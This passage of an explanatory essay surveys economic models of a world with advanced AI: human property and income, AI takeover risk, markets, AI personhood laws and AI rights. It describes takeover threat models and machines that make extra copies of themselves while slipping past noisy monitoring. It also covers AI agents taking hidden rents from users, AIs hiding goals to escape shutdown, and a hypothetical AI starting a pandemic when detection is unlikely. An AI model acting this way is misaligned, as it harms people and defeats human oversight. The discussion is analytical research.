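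A legislature could bring about such a settlement legally. Salib and Goldstein observe that governments rarely tax foreign companies or resident foreigners into ruin, even though neither can vote in national elections, because the country would lose their business. People who only collected rent wouldn't have that protection.

A modest tax would be enough to reduce the share of property that humans hold. In the example behind the first table, a 2% annual tax on human wealth means AIs draw level in year 77 instead of year 115, even if they receive none of the revenue. People are 10 times richer by then, instead of 46 times. A tax that applies to everyone, including AIs, can also reduce what people own. In the earlier example, a household that lives off its own land and never sells could keep it indefinitely. If all landowners must pay 1% of their land's value each year, a household with no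 other income has to sell 1% of its land annually, and after 115 years it has 31% left.

Few AIs would see an ordinary land tax as a threat to property in general, so q would be close to zero. Assadi's argument is therefore much stronger against confiscation than against gradual erosion, though Assadi expects some people to lose their property to wars and revolutions.

### Economies without enforced property

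If the convention broke down altogether, people might still keep some of their property. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed this in 1995 with a model in which two groups each divide their resources between producing and fighting. The ratio of their land holdings equals the ratio of their fighting efforts raised to a power m, which measures how decisive fighting is. If the groups are equal, each spends m/(2−m) of its resources on fighting, which is a third if m is 1/2 and half if m is 2/3. If m is 1 or more, no division of the land is stable and one group ends up with all of it.

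If a unit of AI fighting effort counts for ten times as much as a human one and m is 1/2, people keep about 21% of the land but spend 44% of their resources defending it, while AIs spend 17% of theirs. If m is 2/3, people keep 11% and spend 64%, leaving them the produce of about 4% of the land. People keep this much because the weaker side has more to gain from fighting harder. But they can keep fighting only while what is left is enough to feed them, and AI might well make weapons more decisive.

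Stergios Skaperdas found in 1992 that two parties without property rights may cooperate even in a single encounter if weapons aren't very effective. Other things being equal, the party whose resources are more valuable in production ends up with less power, because it gives up more by arming. If people could fight as well as AIs, this would favour people whose work was nearly worthless.

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007) models an economy in which weaker agents give way to stronger ones without a fight. The strongest agent takes what it likes best, the next strongest chooses from the rest, and so on. If there are 100 units of land and the two strongest agents are AIs that want 60 and 30, people get 10. The result is efficient in the economist's sense that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. But the model assumes a limit to what each agent can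 use. AIs that used all the spare land to make more copies of themselves would leave people nothing, and this would be just as efficient.

People would then depend on gifts. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* models AIs that each care a little about people's welfare, which rises more slowly the more people receive. Each AI stops giving once the total from all of them reaches the level it considers worthwhile, so a thousand equally generous AIs together give no more than one of them would give alone if it could afford the whole amount.

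### Growth and welfare after a takeover

Growiec and Prettner study what happens if AI takes over the most important decisions and people can no longer intervene. They argue that very fast growth requires this takeover. As long as people make the decisions in business, politics and war, slow human judgement limits growth, which they assume is 1.75% a year. After a takeover, output is proportional to the stock of machines, and growth could approach the 20–30% a year at which computing capacity has historically expanded.

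Like Korinek's all-machine economy, this one doesn't need people. An AI that wanted only paperclips could still invest whatever it didn't use up, and its economy could grow just as fast.

Growiec and Prettner calculate the probability of extinction or permanent loss of control as

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1−p₃)p₄,

where p₁ is the probability that AI able to replace all human labour arrives, p₂ that it then takes over, p₃ that its goals conflict with human flourishing, and p₄ that its goals start out well but it can't correct them when they later prove harmful. If p₁ is 90%, p₂ is 50%, and the other two are 10%, the total is 8.6%. Their scheme leads straight from conflicting goals to disaster. If Assadi is right, it needs another branch, in which the AI wants something else but leaves people's property alone. If that happened half the time, the first term would fall from 4.5% to 2.3%.

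They also calculate that a planner acting for humanity should accept a risk of immediate extinction of up to 69% in return for growth of 30% a year, assuming a 1% discount rate and that every doubling of consumption is equally valuable. If the value of consumption instead approaches a ceiling (a risk aversion of 2 rather than 1), the maximum risk falls to about 7 in a million. The planner would accept certain extinction if it were delayed by at least 85 years in the first case, or nearly 1,200 years in the second.

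The very small tolerable risk depends on how far starting consumption is above the level at which life is no better than death. The results fit a ratio of about 47,000, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could get by on $1. Such a person's well-being is already so close to its ceiling that growth can add almost nothing. If the minimum is $1,000, the same formulas give a tolerable risk of about 0.7%, which is still low enough to support Growiec and Prettner's main conclusion that the world spends too little on AI safety.

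Even an AI that cared about people might not respect what they own. Growiec and Prettner point out that an AI that aimed to help the worst-off person would redistribute until everyone consumed the same amount.

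## Whether markets would keep producing for people

Even if AI agents leave human property alone, people still have to buy food with the income from their shares and land. Some firm has to find it profitable to produce that food, although AI agents may do most of the spending.

### What competitive markets guarantee

Economists' best-known reason for trusting markets is the first welfare theorem, which states that every competitive equilibrium is efficient, meaning nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. To prove this, suppose another arrangement made one trader better off and nobody worse off. The trader who gains must receive goods they couldn't afford before, or they would have bought them already. Everyone else must receive goods worth at least what they spent. Together these goods would be worth more than the economy's whole output, which is impossible because firms were already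 producing the most valuable output they could at the equilibrium prices.

This proof does not depend on what the traders want or whether they are human. Suppose an economy has 100 units of energy, each of which can bake one loaf or run one AI for a day. If people have $2 to spend on bread and AIs have $98 to spend on computing, then energy will cost $1 a unit, and the economy will produce two loaves and 98 days of computing. This outcome is efficient even if people need five loaves to survive, because baking three more would leave AIs with less computing.

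Hadfield and Koh pair this result with the second welfare theorem, which says that markets can reach any efficient outcome if somebody first redistributes what the traders own. In the example, firms bake five loaves once people have $5. A market that starves people may therefore be responding correctly to who has the money.

The first theorem also fails if prices can't adjust or if sellers can control them. In the model by Cai and colleagues, where prices are fixed, total welfare is highest when everyone buys from everyone else, yet trade can collapse. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and they report similar evidence from German petrol stations after 2017. If AI bakers doubled the price of bread in the same way, people's $2 would buy one loaf instead of two.

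### Whether an economy needs human buyers

In *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, Reich (2026) asks where demand for AI products will come from once AI has destroyed millions of jobs. Reich notes that companies made about $3.2 trillion of AI deals in the first half of 2026, and argues that AI companies are worth little without enough customers.

But the customers needn't be people, as Korinek's all-machine economy showed. Whatever a firm earns becomes somebody's income, as wages, interest, rent or profit, and whoever receives it can spend it. Iowa State University's *What would happen if Artificial Intelligence could spend money?* treats robots that earn wages as additional consumers, who might buy gear oil and ball joints instead of gas and tacos. Reich is right to worry that most people could lose their incomes, but firms' need for customers won't necessarily prevent that.

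Output can still fall if the income goes to people who neither spend nor invest it. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas describes an island with 100 workers and ten owners. Each owner wants at most ten fish and ten coconuts a day. When machines take over fishing and harvesting, the workers have no wages to spend. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

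Imas also works this out for a whole economy. Let b be what people spend regardless of income, and m the average fraction of income they spend on top of that. Output is then

Y = b/(1−m).

Suppose workers spend 90% of their income and owners spend 20%. If workers receive 60% of all income, m is 0.62, and with b at 38, output is 100. If AI cuts the workers' share to 5%, and cheaper goods raise b only to 40 because people have nearly all they want, m falls to 0.235 and output to 52.

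The result changes if some of the income goes to AIs that spend everything they earn. The last row of the table adds such AIs to Imas's example.

| | Workers' share of income | Owners' share | AIs' share | Output | Consumed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60% | 40% | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| Owners receive nearly everything | 5% | 95% | 0% | 52 | 52 |
| AIs receive half and spend it all | 5% | 45% | 50% | 110 | 55 |

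With AI customers (the last row), output is higher than before automation, but people consume only slightly more than they did in the slump. The growth figures look healthy in this case, so they wouldn't alert governments to the problem as a recession would.

Imas thinks that AI probably won't shrink the economy, because people keep finding new things to want and governments would step in. New wants greatly affect how far the workers' share can drop before output falls. If b rises only to 40, output falls once the share drops below 57%, but if new products doubled b to 76, the share would have to drop below 6%.

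Owners who want no more goods could also invest, which is also spending. Imas calculates that investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50% to keep output at 100. If interest rates couldn't fall far enough to raise investment that much, output would settle at about 37. Imas considers such heavy investment unrealistic unless there are many more profitable projects. It is more plausible in an economy where machines multiply, such as Korinek and Suh's fully automated one, where machines absorb 56% of output.

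A shortage of savings can also shrink an economy. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which people work when young and live on their savings when old. Longer-lasting software at first raises programmers' pay, but the growing stock of old code then competes with them. Wages fall, the young save less, and the stock of equipment shrinks. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting point. If savers lived forever, they would save more as scarce capital earned more interest, which would solve the problem. AIs that owned property could save this way, but they would own the new capital.

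### Why firms might automate too much

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why firms don't hold back from layoffs even when they can see that they will lose customers as a result. Suppose a worker earns $100 for a task that AI can do for $30. If the firm automates the task and the worker recovers only 30% of the lost income from other sources, the worker has $70 less to spend. If workers spend half their income on the industry's products, the industry loses $35 in sales.

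A firm with nine equal rivals bears only a tenth of that loss, or $3.50. It therefore automates any task where fitting the AI into its operations costs less than $66.50. To maximise their joint profit, the ten firms would automate only the tasks where this cost is below $35. If the cost rises steadily from task to task, the industry loses about four fifths of the profit it could have made from automation because the firms compete.

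In the basic version of the model, owners spend nothing on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the problem remains even if owners spend some of their profits there. AI customers could reduce it in an industry that sells things AIs would buy, such as chips, but not in one that sells bread. If AIs received the $30 for each task and spent half of it on the industry's products, lost sales would fall from $35 to $20.

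*Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (Barkan, 2024) models an economy in which output falls 40% because replacing workers with AI raises profit, not because there are too few customers. One firm employs everybody and has a fixed stock of machines, which can run with workers or, once AI is good enough, without them. With Barkan's numbers, the firm produces about 100 units with workers and pays 46 of those units in wages, leaving a profit of about 54. Without workers, it produces 60 units and pays no wages, so its profit rises to 60. If AI then becomes about two thirds more productive, output returns to 100.

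Extra customers wouldn't prevent this drop, because the firm already sells everything it makes. Rival employers wouldn't prevent it in this example either, because by the time the firm has stopped hiring, another worker would add less to output than the lowest wage anyone in the model accepts.

### Machines that make machines

In all of these models, people who own enough can still buy what they want. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which people own all the machines and electricity, and the machines own and buy nothing, yet people end up with nothing to consume.

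The economy has a fixed supply of electricity, and its machines wear out after one generation. People decide how much electricity each machine gets, but the machine's software decides what to do with it. Each machine first makes h copies of itself, which run the same software, and uses whatever output is left to make goods for people. If there are H machines, total output is F(H, 1), where the 1 is the supply of electricity. Since every machine needs a replacement, people can consume

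C = F(H, 1) − H.

A simple production function, F = 4H/(1+H), where F is output and H is the number of machines, shows what can happen, although it doesn't meet all of Ely and Szentes's technical conditions. With one machine, output is 2. One unit replaces the machine and people consume the other, which is the most they can get. With two machines, output is about 2.67, and people consume the 0.67 left after both are replaced. With three, output is 3, and replacing the machines uses all of it.

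In the best outcome, each machine makes exactly one copy of itself before it makes anything else. The danger is that an error produces a machine that makes slightly more than one. Ely and Szentes find that whether market prices would stop such machines from spreading depends on what buyers can see.

If buyers know exactly how each machine behaves, prices can stop machines that make extra copies of themselves from spreading. Suppose that goods, electricity and a normal machine all cost $1 a unit, and nobody will pay for a machine that makes more than one copy. The owner of a machine that makes 1.5 copies could give it a dollar's worth of electricity, but would get only 50 cents' worth of goods and some copies that nobody wants, so the owner leaves it unplugged. Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient outcome can be stable in this case. Knowing how the machines behave is not enough by itself,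 though. If buyers still paid $1 for every machine, owners would earn as much from extra copies as from goods, and the 1.5-copy machines would spread.

If buyers can't tell machines apart, every machine sells for the same price and gets the same amount of electricity. A type that makes 1.5 copies of itself each generation would then grow from one machine in a million to one in a hundred in 23 generations. Ely and Szentes prove that in this case the only stable outcome is one where machines make nothing but machines. In the example, three machines share the electricity and each makes one copy. No new type can outgrow them, because they already use all their output to copy themselves. Machines and electricity are worth nothing in this outcome, so the people who own them have no income.

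### How much monitoring helps

Ely and Szentes's third case is the most realistic. Before buying a machine, a buyer sees a noisy reading of how many copies its maker produced. The error lies between −a and a, so if a is 0.1, normal machines give readings between 0.9 and 1.1.

Take a machine that makes h copies, where h is a little more than one. The worst that can happen to it is that owners destroy all its copies whenever the reading is above the normal range. Even then, its type multiplies each generation by at least

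h × G(1 + a − h),

where G(x) is the probability that the error is below x.

Suppose the density of errors is a triangle that peaks at zero error and falls to zero at −a and a. If a machine makes 1 + δ copies, the chance that its reading reveals the excess is δ²/(2a²). With a = 0.1 and 1.01 copies, that chance is 0.5%, so the machine's type grows by about 0.5% a generation (1.01 × 0.995 ≈ 1.005).

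The advantage of making extra copies is proportional to δ, but the risk of detection is proportional to δ², so the advantage is larger when δ is small enough. A machine that makes as many as 1.15 copies is detected 87.5% of the time, and if owners destroy the copies they catch, its type soon dies out. Ely and Szentes conclude that unless the readings are perfect, the only stable outcome is the one in which people consume nothing.

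The table shows how well the most successful type does at different levels of accuracy, still assuming that owners destroy every copy they catch.

| Largest error (a) | Copies made by the most successful type | Growth per generation | Generations to go from one in a million to one in a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 10% | 93 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.5% | about 1,900 |
| 0.01 | 1.0001 | 0.005% | about 184,000 |

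Making the readings ten times as accurate slows the spread about a hundredfold. If a generation lasted a month, the last row would correspond to roughly 15,000 years. Ely and Szentes call even the slightest lack of transparency catastrophic. In their model it eventually is, but good monitoring could delay the catastrophe for longer than anyone needs. They don't model how the economy gets from a few faulty machines to zero consumption, so their theorem doesn't show when the collapse would happen.

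The proof also requires the error's probability density to be continuous, so that it falls smoothly to zero at the edges of the range. If instead every error between −0.1 and 0.1 is equally likely, a machine that makes 1.01 copies is detected 5% of the time. Its type then multiplies by 1.01 × 0.95, or about 0.96, so it shrinks. The same happens to every type that makes extra copies, provided that a, the largest possible error, is below one half.

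This invalidates the proof, but the conclusion may still hold. The calculation assumes that owners destroy every machine with an abnormal reading, and some might instead buy such machines cheaply and run them. If a law made owners scrap them, the efficient outcome would be stable with this kind of error. But real measurement errors usually tail off gradually, which favours Ely and Szentes's argument.

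### Are these machines realistic?

Buyers in the model judge each machine by a single reading, but they could judge copies of the same software together. With triangular errors of up to 0.1, the average reading from 1,000 copies would typically be off by about 0.0013, so a type that makes 1.01 copies would be easy to spot. Buyers would need to know which machines run the same software, but not how that software works.

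The most doubtful assumption is that people can unplug machines but can't change their software. An owner could wipe a machine and install a trusted version of its software. A computer can also compare a program with the original and find any copying error in seconds. Either precaution would prevent the kind of accident that Ely and Szentes use to motivate the model.

Neither would help if the trusted version itself made too many copies, or if AI systems wrote their own successors. Ely and Szentes point out that developers already use AI to train AI. A new model is supposed to differ from the old one, so comparing the two can't show whether one of the differences is a slight bias towards computing. Ely and Szentes's model seems more convincing as a description of AI training AI than of robots building robots.

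The final outcome also depends on the model's assumption that people have no direct use for electricity. If they always wanted more of it to heat their homes, its price couldn't fall to zero, and nobody would pay for power to run machines that only replace themselves. That would rule out the outcome where people consume nothing, but machines that make slightly too many copies could still spread.

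Hadfield and Koh call the result a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, which it is if only people's wants count. If the machines were traders who wanted copies of themselves, the all-machine economy would be efficient, because people could consume something only if the machines had fewer copies of themselves.

### When AI agents do people's shopping

Human spending leads markets to produce what people want only if the spending reflects what they want. People may soon leave much of their shopping to AI agents, which could make markets work better by comparing every price. But Hadfield and Koh explain that agents' mistakes about what their users want distort prices unless the mistakes are independent and average out to zero, and the market has many buyers.

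Suppose a million people each want to spend $50 on apples and $50 on pears, and each person's agent shifts $10 towards one fruit or the other at random. Total spending on apples will typically be off by about 0.02%, so prices hardly move, although each person gets slightly too much of one fruit and too little of the other. Now suppose all the agents run on the same model, which leans towards apples. They spend $60 million on apples and $40 million on pears, and if the harvests are equal, apples cost 50% more than pears. That year people eat the same fruit as they would have anyway, because they eat the whole harvest. But growers see the prices and plant more apples, and in later years people get too few pears.

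Shared mistakes of this kind seem likely if a few companies supply most of the models. Hadfield and Koh add that agents might favour certain marketplaces, or that a third party might manipulate them. An agent with goals of its own could deliberately favour some marketplaces and take an agency rent from its user's purchases. People's money would then pay for what AIs want, even if AIs had no money of their own.

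AI agents' mistakes can also help consumers. Hadfield and Koh cite Dai and Koh (2024), who find that these errors can lower prices enough to save consumers more than the errors cost them. For example, a seller with no costs and 100 customers who each value a product at $10 would charge $10 and earn $1,000. If the agents of half the customers wrongly think the product is worth only $6, the seller earns $500 at a price of $10 but $600 at a price of $6. The seller therefore cuts the price to $6, and every customer gains $4.

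Some choices, such as finding a partner, don't involve prices. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" look for partners for people by searching through an unlimited number of other clones. If compatibility depends on enough traits, small errors in how the clones represent people add up, and a person does better by meeting two people face to face than by relying on the clones.

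### Would markets still need to serve people?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that markets serve people largely because people work and spend. Firms have to pay workers, and they decide what to make based on what workers buy. If AIs did the work and made more and more of the spending decisions, firms would have less reason to pay people or to make what people want, even if no AI ever tried to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar changes in culture and government, with the changes in each area worsening those in the others.

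Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this decline. In relative disempowerment, people may get richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

Firms may keep producing for people even if people's share of total spending falls. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold while people's share of spending falls from 100% to 1%. People then spend ten times as much as before. If a new drug costs $1 billion to develop and people used to spend $2 billion on drugs like it, they might now spend $20 billion, and some firm will develop it. But if AIs have bid up the price of laboratories, power and computing enough to raise the development cost to $30 billion, no firm will develop it.

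Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, finds the economic argument unconvincing. He argues that people start out owning the capital, so if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If AIs do earn wages, copying AIs may drive those wages down to subsistence, or governments can tax them. Competition doesn't require AIs to own anything either, since a person can let an AI invest their money without supervising it. Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people, which he thinks is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power while AIs do what their developers want.

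This is a good objection if the AIs are faithful, but it offers most people little reassurance, because an economy can be perfectly efficient while producing only what a few hundred owners want. Ely and Szentes's model shows how people could own everything and still consume very little if the AIs are not quite faithful. Davidson accepts that mild misalignment could make gradual disempowerment possible, and sketches a world with about 20 leading AI companies in which people come to think it is fine for AIs to use some resources for their own purposes. In this scenario, investors who disagree have to use the same AIs to keep up, and become a shrinking minority.

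Matthew Barnett asks whether losing relative power would be bad at all. In a comment on Kulveit's 2025 forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that few people now regret the decline of the aristocracy, which Millidge used as a warning. The comparison works for a loss of relative power, but not for people becoming so poor that they can no longer afford food.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who saw themselves losing control would organise, protest and change the rules, perhaps well before AI could do most work. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which the expectation of a failure is enough to cause one, because the fear of disempowerment could change the course of AI long before anyone was disempowered.

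Jedlička is right that people rarely accept a decline passively, but their power to resist may decline too. Workers have often won concessions by going on strike, which works only if employers need their labor. A boycott hurts firms in proportion to what the boycotters spend. If people do 60% of all spending, they can cost firms more than half their sales, but if they do 2%, firms may hardly notice.

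## Legal ownership for AI agents and policies for human income

For now, people decide who may own things, which gives them a stronger tool than the boycott. Under American law, an AI agent can't own anything or make an enforceable contract in its own name. Salib and Goldstein describe AI systems as the property of the companies that create them, so a company may sell an AI's work, keep the proceeds and delete the AI.

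### Bans on legal personality

Legislators in 12 US states have proposed laws to prevent AI from gaining legal personhood, and four states have passed them, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Only two of the four laws are clearly bans, although AI Frontiers describes them all that way. Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) forbid legal personality for AI, along with animals and parts of nature. North Dakota's legislature removed the ban from its 2023 bill and passed only a general definition of "person" (Liebman, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, 2026). Tennessee's law of April 2026 also looks like a definition. The bill tracker FastDemocracy summarises it as clarifying that "person" in the state's code does not include AI, software or any type of machine.

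More states may follow. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The bill doesn't seem to have become law.

Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which has not passed, goes furthest in restricting property ownership. An AI could not hold title to land, bank accounts or digital assets, and could not be a company director. Anything it acquired would belong to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". Three different companies often handle these activities, and the bill doesn't set an order of priority among them.

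These laws change little, because AI systems have no legal rights now. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI systems as legal persons on their own initiative. Courts will still have to decide who pays when an AI does damage. A law California passed in 2025 stops developers from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously (Random Lengths News, *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI*, 2025).

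### Companies run by AI agents

An AI may not need legal personality if it can control a company, which already has it. Some lawyers have argued for about a decade that software could run an American limited liability company under existing law. The firm ClawBank says its agent Manfred has set up its own company, with a tax number, an insured bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet. La Nación's *Por primera vez dos agentes de IA negociaron, firmaron y ejecutaron* reports ClawBank's claim that two of its agents also negotiated and signed a contract. But the founder had told them to find another legal entity and buy or sell something, so the goal wasn't their own.

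Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, may create a special legal form for AI agents. Its Secretary of State and the head of the company Norm AI proposed the "artificial intelligence company" in Fortune (2026), arguing that a ban wouldn't work and that a legal identity would give courts an entity to hold liable for damages. An AI agent would run the company, which could own assets and sue, and would have to log its activities. According to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, each company would have a single member, either a person or another entity, who must keep it adequately funded. The member would be liable for the company's debts only after underfunding it, breaking the law or committing fraud. Legislators could take up the draft in January 2027.

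Critics mostly object to the limited liability. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an* reports that Representative James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, fears the plan would protect AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless conduct. For human incomes, the identity of the member matters more. If the member is a person, the profits ultimately belong to that person, but if one AI-run company could be the member of another, it would be much harder to find anyone who owns them.

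Argentina's President Javier Milei wrote that human shareholders could take part in "non-human corporations" but would not be required. His government's bill does require a human administrator, according to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*. An administrator supervises a company without owning it, so a company with no human shareholders would still come close to being an AI that owns property. Pessarini, in *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*, reports that the academic proposal behind the bill included insurance, a jointly liable human committee and an off switch, none of which the bill specifies. The bill was still in committee in late September 2026.

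Brensing (2026) proposes legal personality as a way to govern AI through cooperation and is developing a pilot that uses limited companies in the European Union.

### The growth case for AI rights

Salib and Goldstein argue that AI rights would reduce the risk of conflict, but they also have an economic argument, which they summarise in Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*. They expect AIs as capable as people to have some goals their owners don't share. Such AIs would be unfree workers, and economies that relied on unfree workers have usually done badly. They give four reasons:

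- Workers who can't keep what they earn have little reason to make an effort.
- They have no reason to innovate either, because the owner gets any invention. Owners may also resist inventions that make their workers less valuable, as slaveholders in the American South did.
- They can't move to the work that pays best. OpenAI is unlikely to let its best model do research for Anthropic, and an AI that never sees a wage doesn't learn where it would be most useful.
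- The law can influence them only through their owners. An AI can't bind itself to a promise, and nobody can sue it for damage.

Salib and Goldstein would let AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. They don't think AIs need political rights such as voting.

Their main historical evidence is the end of Russian serfdom in 1861. They cite the economists Andrei Markevich and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, who found that abolition raised industrial output by 39% to 86% and total output by nearly 18%. They also mention that East German energy workers were less than half as productive as West German ones, and that private plots on about 3% of the Soviet Union's sown land grew around half the country's food. The last two comparisons are weaker evidence about unfree labour, because planned economies also had badly set prices, poor management and poor equipment.

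The Russian figures include the freed serfs' own consumption, so a former serf who grew more grain and ate it raised both output and human welfare. If a freed AI earns more and spends it on chips, output also rises, but people may get nothing. Suppose AI rights produced a one-time 18% rise in output. People would then be better off only if AIs took less than about 15% of total output.

Salib and Goldstein also note that unfree labour was often immensely profitable for the owners and harmful to almost everyone else. This is a good reason to free AIs if a few companies would otherwise keep the gains. If ordinary people owned the AIs, they would be in the landlords' position, and how landlords fared under the Russian reform would be a better guide to what people would gain by freeing them.

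### Does an AI need wages?

Serfs who worked harder risked higher dues the next year, so they had reason to hold back. A landlord could not change what they were like and could only watch and punish them. An AI developer, by contrast, can reward effort during training, keep the version that works hardest and make many copies of it. For the models that Zhou and Ackerman tested, an instruction to try hard worked better than a chance to fund a cause the models preferred.

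Training can reward only effort that someone can measure. If a research project takes five years to show results, an AI that did 80% of what it could might look the same as one that did all it could. Firms have the same problem with executives, so they give them shares. An AI with a stake in the result might similarly work better, if it cares about what the money can buy.

Under current law, an owner could promise an AI a bonus, such as a month of computing time for its own projects. But the owner could cancel the bonus, or delete the AI, as soon as the work was finished. Contract and property rights would make the promise believable. If the aim is to get AIs to work harder, this is probably the best argument for granting those rights.

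The argument about innovation seems weaker. Human researchers usually sign their inventions over to their employers, who still innovate because they profit from the results. But those researchers also have a salary, a reputation and the freedom to leave. The argument about allocation is weaker still when the worker is software. If an AI as good at physics as Einstein works in customer service, its developer can run another copy in a physics department. The scarce input is the hardware, and its owners can see which customers pay most. A developer might still refuse to serve a rival, but that is a competition problem that other laws can address.

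Accountability depends on how much an AI has to lose. AI Frontiers suggests that judges could cut off a lawbreaking AI's access to computing power, which would deter it even if it felt no fear. But an AI with $40,000 can't pay for $1 million of damage. If it could make $100,000 by breaking the law, it would come out ahead even if it were certain to be fined its entire $40,000. The historian Yuval Noah Harari similarly objects to the Argentine plan because prison, the penalty executives fear most, is irrelevant to an AI. Victims would often recover more money if the company that deployed the AI were liable.

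Salib and Goldstein doubt that owners could force AIs to work well, partly because they think AIs are harder to monitor and punish than people. Their doubts are reasonable for very capable AIs with their own goals, but the comparison with serfs exaggerates the drawbacks of owning AIs that developers can still retrain.

### Who would pay to build a free AI?

If an AI kept everything it earned, no company would spend billions of dollars to train it. Salib and Goldstein suggest giving developers a share of their AIs' earnings. This could work well for developers but would leave the AIs with little.

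In the earlier example, an AI earns $50,000 a year and costs $10,000 to run, and its pay is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of AIs. If anyone may make copies but the developer receives 25% of what each copy earns, copying stops when an AI's pay falls to $13,333, because the $10,000 left after the royalty only covers the running cost. There are then about 14 AIs for each original one, and the developer receives about $47,000 a year from them.

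With a 50% royalty, copying would stop at 6.25 AIs, each paid $20,000, and the developer would collect $62,500. A developer that owned every copy and chose the most profitable number would make the same amount, so developers would lose nothing under AI rights if they could set the royalty. But the AIs would again have only their running costs, and the developer would get the wage that was supposed to make them work harder.

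As a compromise, the royalty could expire after a fixed term, as patents do. It would pay for the training and later let AIs keep more of their earnings, unless copying had already pushed their pay down to the cost of running them.

### When people would break even

Salib and Goldstein accept that AI rights would transfer resources from people to AIs. They argue that faster growth would eventually outweigh the loss. Suppose AIs take a share s of output and their freedom raises growth from g to g′. Human income overtakes what it would have been without AI rights after

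t = −ln(1 − s) / (g′ − g).

If AIs take half of output and growth rises from 3% to 5%, human income takes about 35 years (0.693/0.02) to reach the level it would have had if growth had stayed at 3% and humans had kept all output. The table gives the number of years for other cases, also starting from 3% growth.

| Share taken by AIs | Growth rises to 5% | Growth rises to 4% | Growth rises to 3.5% |
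|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 11 | 21 |
| 25% | 14 | 29 | 58 |
| 50% | 35 | 69 | 139 |
| 90% | 115 | 230 | 461 |

People's annual income catches up in year 35, but their total income doesn't catch up until about year 52. If they discount future income by 3% a year, it takes 63 years. Someone who is 60 when the law changes would probably never benefit.

The calculation may also overstate how much people would lose from AI rights, since people don't receive all of the output even when they own the AIs. If AIs without rights already diverted 20% of output as agency rents, and AIs with rights openly received half of output instead, people would catch up after 23 years rather than 35.

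It is less clear that growth would stay higher. Better effort and allocation would normally raise output once, as the end of serfdom did, and only more innovation would keep raising it. An economy where machines build machines is an exception, because higher productivity also speeds up growth. In the AK model from the beginning, with A = 0.5 and half of output saved, growth is 25% a year. If AI rights made machines 18% more productive, growth would rise to 29.5%, and people who gave up half of output would catch up with what they would otherwise have had in about 15 years. Land and energy would have to remain plentiful for that long.

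A rising AI share weakens the argument more. If people's share of output started at half and shrank by 1% a year, this would halve the benefit of faster growth, and people would need 69 years to catch up. If their share shrank by 2% a year, they would never catch up.

A decline of that size is quite possible. In the earlier example, where people spend 5% of their wealth each year and AIs spend 1%, people's share falls at least that fast once AIs own half. If income follows wealth and AIs start with half, human income relative to what it would have been is

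1 / (e^(0.02t) + e^(−0.02t)).

With AI rights, people's income starts at half of what it would be without those rights and falls further behind from then on, although it keeps growing. If AI rights raised growth by five percentage points instead of two, people would catch up after 28 years. The case for AI rights therefore depends at least as much on how AIs save as on how hard they work.

### Giving AIs a stake

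In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett argues for letting AIs legally own property, for reasons that don't depend on faster growth. Barnett thinks the first AIs with their own long-term goals will probably be too weak to take over, but their owners will be able to shut them down or alter them at any time, which gives them reason to hide their goals and escape. If they could own property, they could pursue their goals openly, and people would at least know what those goals were. Barnett adds that the policy would do little harm if AIs share human goals, because they could give their earnings away. Developers could still monitor them.

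One commenter compares this to giving burglars money so that they won't have to sneak in at night. Whatever the law allows, an AI that wants something the law forbids has reason to look for a secret way to get it. The commenter imagines an AI that could double its wealth if the people managing its business partner died in a pandemic. If it starts one, it has a 40% chance of getting caught. Even if it would then lose everything, its expected wealth is 1.2 times what it has now, so it goes ahead.

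Barnett replies that a well-chosen set of rights would make cooperation the better option for the vast majority of AIs. In the commenter's example, cooperation is the better option only if the chance of catching the AI is at least 50%. Ownership helps because an AI with nothing to lose wouldn't be deterred by any chance of being fined, but it can't replace good detection.

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who wrote about capital with Trammell, also starts from the premise that people's shares and any future tax on AIs will be worth something only if AIs keep using human legal systems. Americans with six-figure incomes already pay about 20% of their income to support the old. They pay because leaving or becoming outlaws would be worse, not because they care about retirees, and they might well leave if the rate were 99%. Patel thinks AIs would accept similar taxes for similar reasons, and that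 they would grow faster by leasing factories and power from people than by starting from nothing in a desert.

A tax like that would improve Salib and Goldstein's bargain for people. If AIs received half of output and paid a fifth of their share to people, people would have 60% of output and would break even after 26 years instead of 35.

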